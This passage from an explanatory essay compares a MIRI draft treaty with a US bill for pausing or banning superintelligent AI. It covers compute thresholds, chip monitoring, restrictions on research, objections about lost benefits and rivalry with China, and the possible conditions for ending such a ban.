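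The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore offer other governments security and access to AI, and sanction those that refused to join.

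The treaty would work in four steps:

1. Governments find the existing AI chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They also track new chips from the factory onwards.
2. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip, has to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors check whether the chips in these facilities are running existing models or training new ones. At first they need physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking.
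4. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP is forbidden. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires approval and monitoring, and anything smaller is free.

The upper limit on training computation is low. Training Switzerland's Apertus took about six times that amount, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would do much more harm than setting it too low.

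The cap on chips supports the limits on training. Assume again that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

16 × (4×10^14) = 6.4×10^15 operations a second

10^22 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6×10^6 seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds, or 5 years

Someone with the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility could break the rule on approval in less than three weeks, but would need five years to reach the level that is banned outright.

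Article VIII of the treaty also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. For example, a way to train one model across thousands of small, scattered groups of chips would help violators avoid inspectors. The article classes restricted research as either controlled or prohibited, and leaves people free to work on specific applications. Governments would look for forbidden research by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers.

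| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The United States | Eventually every country, led by the United States and China |
| Computation | Pause at 10^25 FLOP or more | Approval above 10^22 FLOP; prohibition above 10^24 |
| Forbidden at any scale | Superintelligence and systems with precursor abilities | Research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
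| Existing AI | Stays in use, unless the department finds it dangerous | Stays in use on monitored chips |
| When it ends | The pause ends when the department is ready; the ban is permanent | When development is safe enough to resume |

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their treaty. The world would lose some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the powers in the agreement could help authoritarian governments. They admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but two governments would then make decisions for everyone else, at least at first. People in other countries would be safer if the treaty worked, but they would have little say in it.

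### A university group finds a cheaper method

Suppose a university group with eight H100s discovers how to train general language models with a hundredth of the usual computation. The group tests its method on a small model, using 5×10^21 FLOP over about 18 days. It has no product in mind and wants to publish.

The group could probably continue its work under the American bill. Its test used one two-thousandth of the 10^25-operation threshold for advanced AI, and its small model has none of the precursor abilities. According to The Standard, the ban would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence, but a training method is an idea rather than a system. The group's position would be weaker if an AI agent had discovered the method, because that would look like AI building AI.

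After publication, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to build a model that had previously needed 10^26. That is a tenth of the bill's threshold, so the pause would not apply. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, so this gap could last several months. The permanent ban would still cover a superintelligence trained this way, but officials might not learn what the system could do until somebody had built it.

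Under the treaty, the group's chips and test would be legal, but its research might not be. The research controls target progress such as a much cheaper way to train general models. The group would presumably need permission if the treaty classed the work as controlled, and would have to stop if the treaty classed it as prohibited. If the method worked only for predicting the shapes of proteins, the group could rely on the freedom to work on specific applications.

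Researchers often can't tell in advance how widely a method will apply. The *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, began as a better way to translate. Under Article VIII, it might have passed as work on a specific application until others noticed what else it could do. An inspector who counted the university's chips would find nothing wrong, so the authorities would have to rely on what the researchers told them.

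### How long a limit on computation lasts

A training method that needs less compute loosens every limit in the treaty. If the university group's method became public, models below the 10^24 FLOP prohibition threshold could be as capable as those that take 10^26 FLOP today. Someone violating the treaty with 160 hidden chips, worth about $5 million in total, could train such a model in six months.

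Gradual progress can also have this effect. Suppose that better methods and data cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. A system that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^24 after about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 ≈ 100. If restrictions on research slowed progress so that the requirement only halved every two years, the same reduction would take about 13 years. In this example, adding controls on research to a limit on computation gives about nine more years than the limit alone.

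Governments could also keep lowering the limit, a step that Scher and colleagues' proposal would allow. But the cap of 16 chips would have to fall too, and inspectors would eventually have to supervise machines that small companies and hobbyists own. Lowering the limit would not affect existing models. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights, and researchers may find ways to improve such a model with very little extra training.

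A ban that lasts for decades probably has to restrict ideas, which is the hardest part to justify. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret since 1946, but far more people work on AI, and much of what they discover takes only a few pages to explain. In the United States, a rule against publishing a training method would face a strong First Amendment challenge. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions they propose are narrow. They might start out narrow, but a council would have good reason to widen them if it saw limits on computation failing.

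The restrictions could also hamper safety research, because some of it, such as training with human feedback, has made AI more capable. Studying what happens inside a model may show how to control it and also how to train it more cheaply. If officials prohibited every method with both effects, they would slow work that could eventually make the ban unnecessary. They could instead allow such research in a few secure laboratories and review the results before publication. That would protect more safety work but make it harder for outside scientists to check.

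### Lost benefits and rivals abroad

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to Sanders and Casar's announcement before they had published the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argued that these benefits were "already tangible" while many of the worst risks were speculative, and that safety research should continue alongside development.

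The tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, and both the bill and the treaty would leave most of it in use. The bill would also permit more advanced systems after the pause if they passed the department's review and had none of the forbidden abilities. Castro's objection is stronger against the treaty, which would stop anyone from training a new general model, even one the size of Apertus. Drexler's specialised services could replace some of what was lost, but many of the best ones now depend on large general models.

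A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that unrestricted development has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year ban would reduce this to 5 per cent. There are about eight billion people:

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million deaths avoided, on average

About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. The forbidden AI would have to prevent two thirds of those deaths for the delay to lose as many lives as it saved. But if the ban reduced the risk of extinction by only one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, and that share would fall to about 13 per cent. The calculation leaves out poverty and illness, which count against delay, and future generations, whose loss would make extinction much worse.

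Castro has a point when he calls the risk speculative, because nobody can measure the 10 per cent. Still, it isn't a fringe estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. How much a ban would reduce the risk is just as uncertain, because a decade of delay helps only if people use it to learn how to control AI.

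Castro's other objection is that China won't stop just because the United States does. This is a convincing argument against a long American ban with no treaty. Finke estimates the American lead at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate six, so a pause of a year or more could eliminate it. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but Congress can't make a president negotiate a treaty he doesn't want.

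Rendall and colleagues answer that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race might provoke it to start. They also warn that governments may go to war if they fear a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Castro calls such an advantage a reason to stay ahead, but his argument assumes that the leading country could control what it built. If it couldn't, Americans would be in danger whichever country finished first.

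Enforcing the treaty could also lead to war. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt a forbidden project. A government might regard an attack on its data centres as an act of war, especially if the intelligence behind it was wrong. Reliable inspections would lower this risk by letting a country prove that it was keeping to the rules. A short, conditional pause by the United States might be a sensible way to begin negotiations, but its leaders would have to decide beforehand what to do if China refused.

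### What could end an agreement

A government would be reluctant to sign a treaty if it didn't know how the restrictions might end. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found little help, because none of them specified particular achievements that would end the whole agreement. Most only explained how a country could leave. He therefore considers what might justify raising a limit on computation, and grades each possibility on how accurately it reflects the danger and how easily countries could verify it:

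| What would justify raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified in advance | Medium | High |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High |
| A country cites extraordinary events and withdraws | Low | Low |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High |
| A single global project is running | Medium | High |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced | High | Medium |

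A treaty with no exit condition generally ends only if every party consents. One government could therefore keep the ban in force after the danger had passed, perhaps because it was behind in AI and didn't want to fall further behind. A ban with a fixed term avoids this, but developers who expected it to expire could stockpile chips and prepare for a sudden burst of training.

A right to withdraw makes a treaty more attractive to sign, but countries may disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognise its departure. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty. He imagines that a country outside the treaty has bought enough chips to match the signatories and begun building a data centre. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about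 four months, so the signatories would have just enough time to respond.

Finke's high grade for how easily an absence of incidents can be verified is generous, because people may disagree about whether an AI or its user caused the harm. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious people. Somebody who wanted to prolong the ban could also cause an incident deliberately. More importantly, a safe record with weak systems is little evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

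Scher and colleagues would keep the ban until there were strong controls on misuse, a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, and a global project that proceeded with due caution. Confirming that the project existed would be easy, but judging whether it was cautious would be much harder. Its leaders would still have to decide when more powerful AI was safe to build. Any country whose participation the treaty required could also prolong the ban by staying out.

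Of the possible conditions for lifting a ban, progress in safety most directly addresses the danger, but experts disagree about how much would be enough. A council of experts could estimate the chance of extinction with and without the ban, but governments might reject its estimate because they worry more about unemployment or would accept more risk. Finke considers more specific goals, such as a mathematical proof that a useful system will behave safely, but many developers think such proofs are out of reach. Another goal is a complete explanation of a capable model's outputs in terms people understand, but researchers haven't agreed on how to tell when an explanation is complete.

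A treaty could instead require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one protected system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that had relied on the first trial would have raised the limit too early.

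Researchers can test a method for controlling superintelligence on existing systems, but these may be too weak to defeat the method, and the ban forbids building a stronger system to find out. Scientists face much the same problem with mirror bacteria. Raising the ban's capability limit in small steps would help, since each generation of models would be only slightly more capable than the last, but a method that worked on one generation could still fail suddenly on the next.

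Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. His agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out what developers must show about rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If governments could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives researchers time to learn, but a government that wanted to resume development could end the ban by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. Finke suggests that approval by a smaller group of countries might be enough, so that one government could not block the rest. In practice the United States and China would have to be in that group, and either could still end the ban by withholding approval until the agreement expired.
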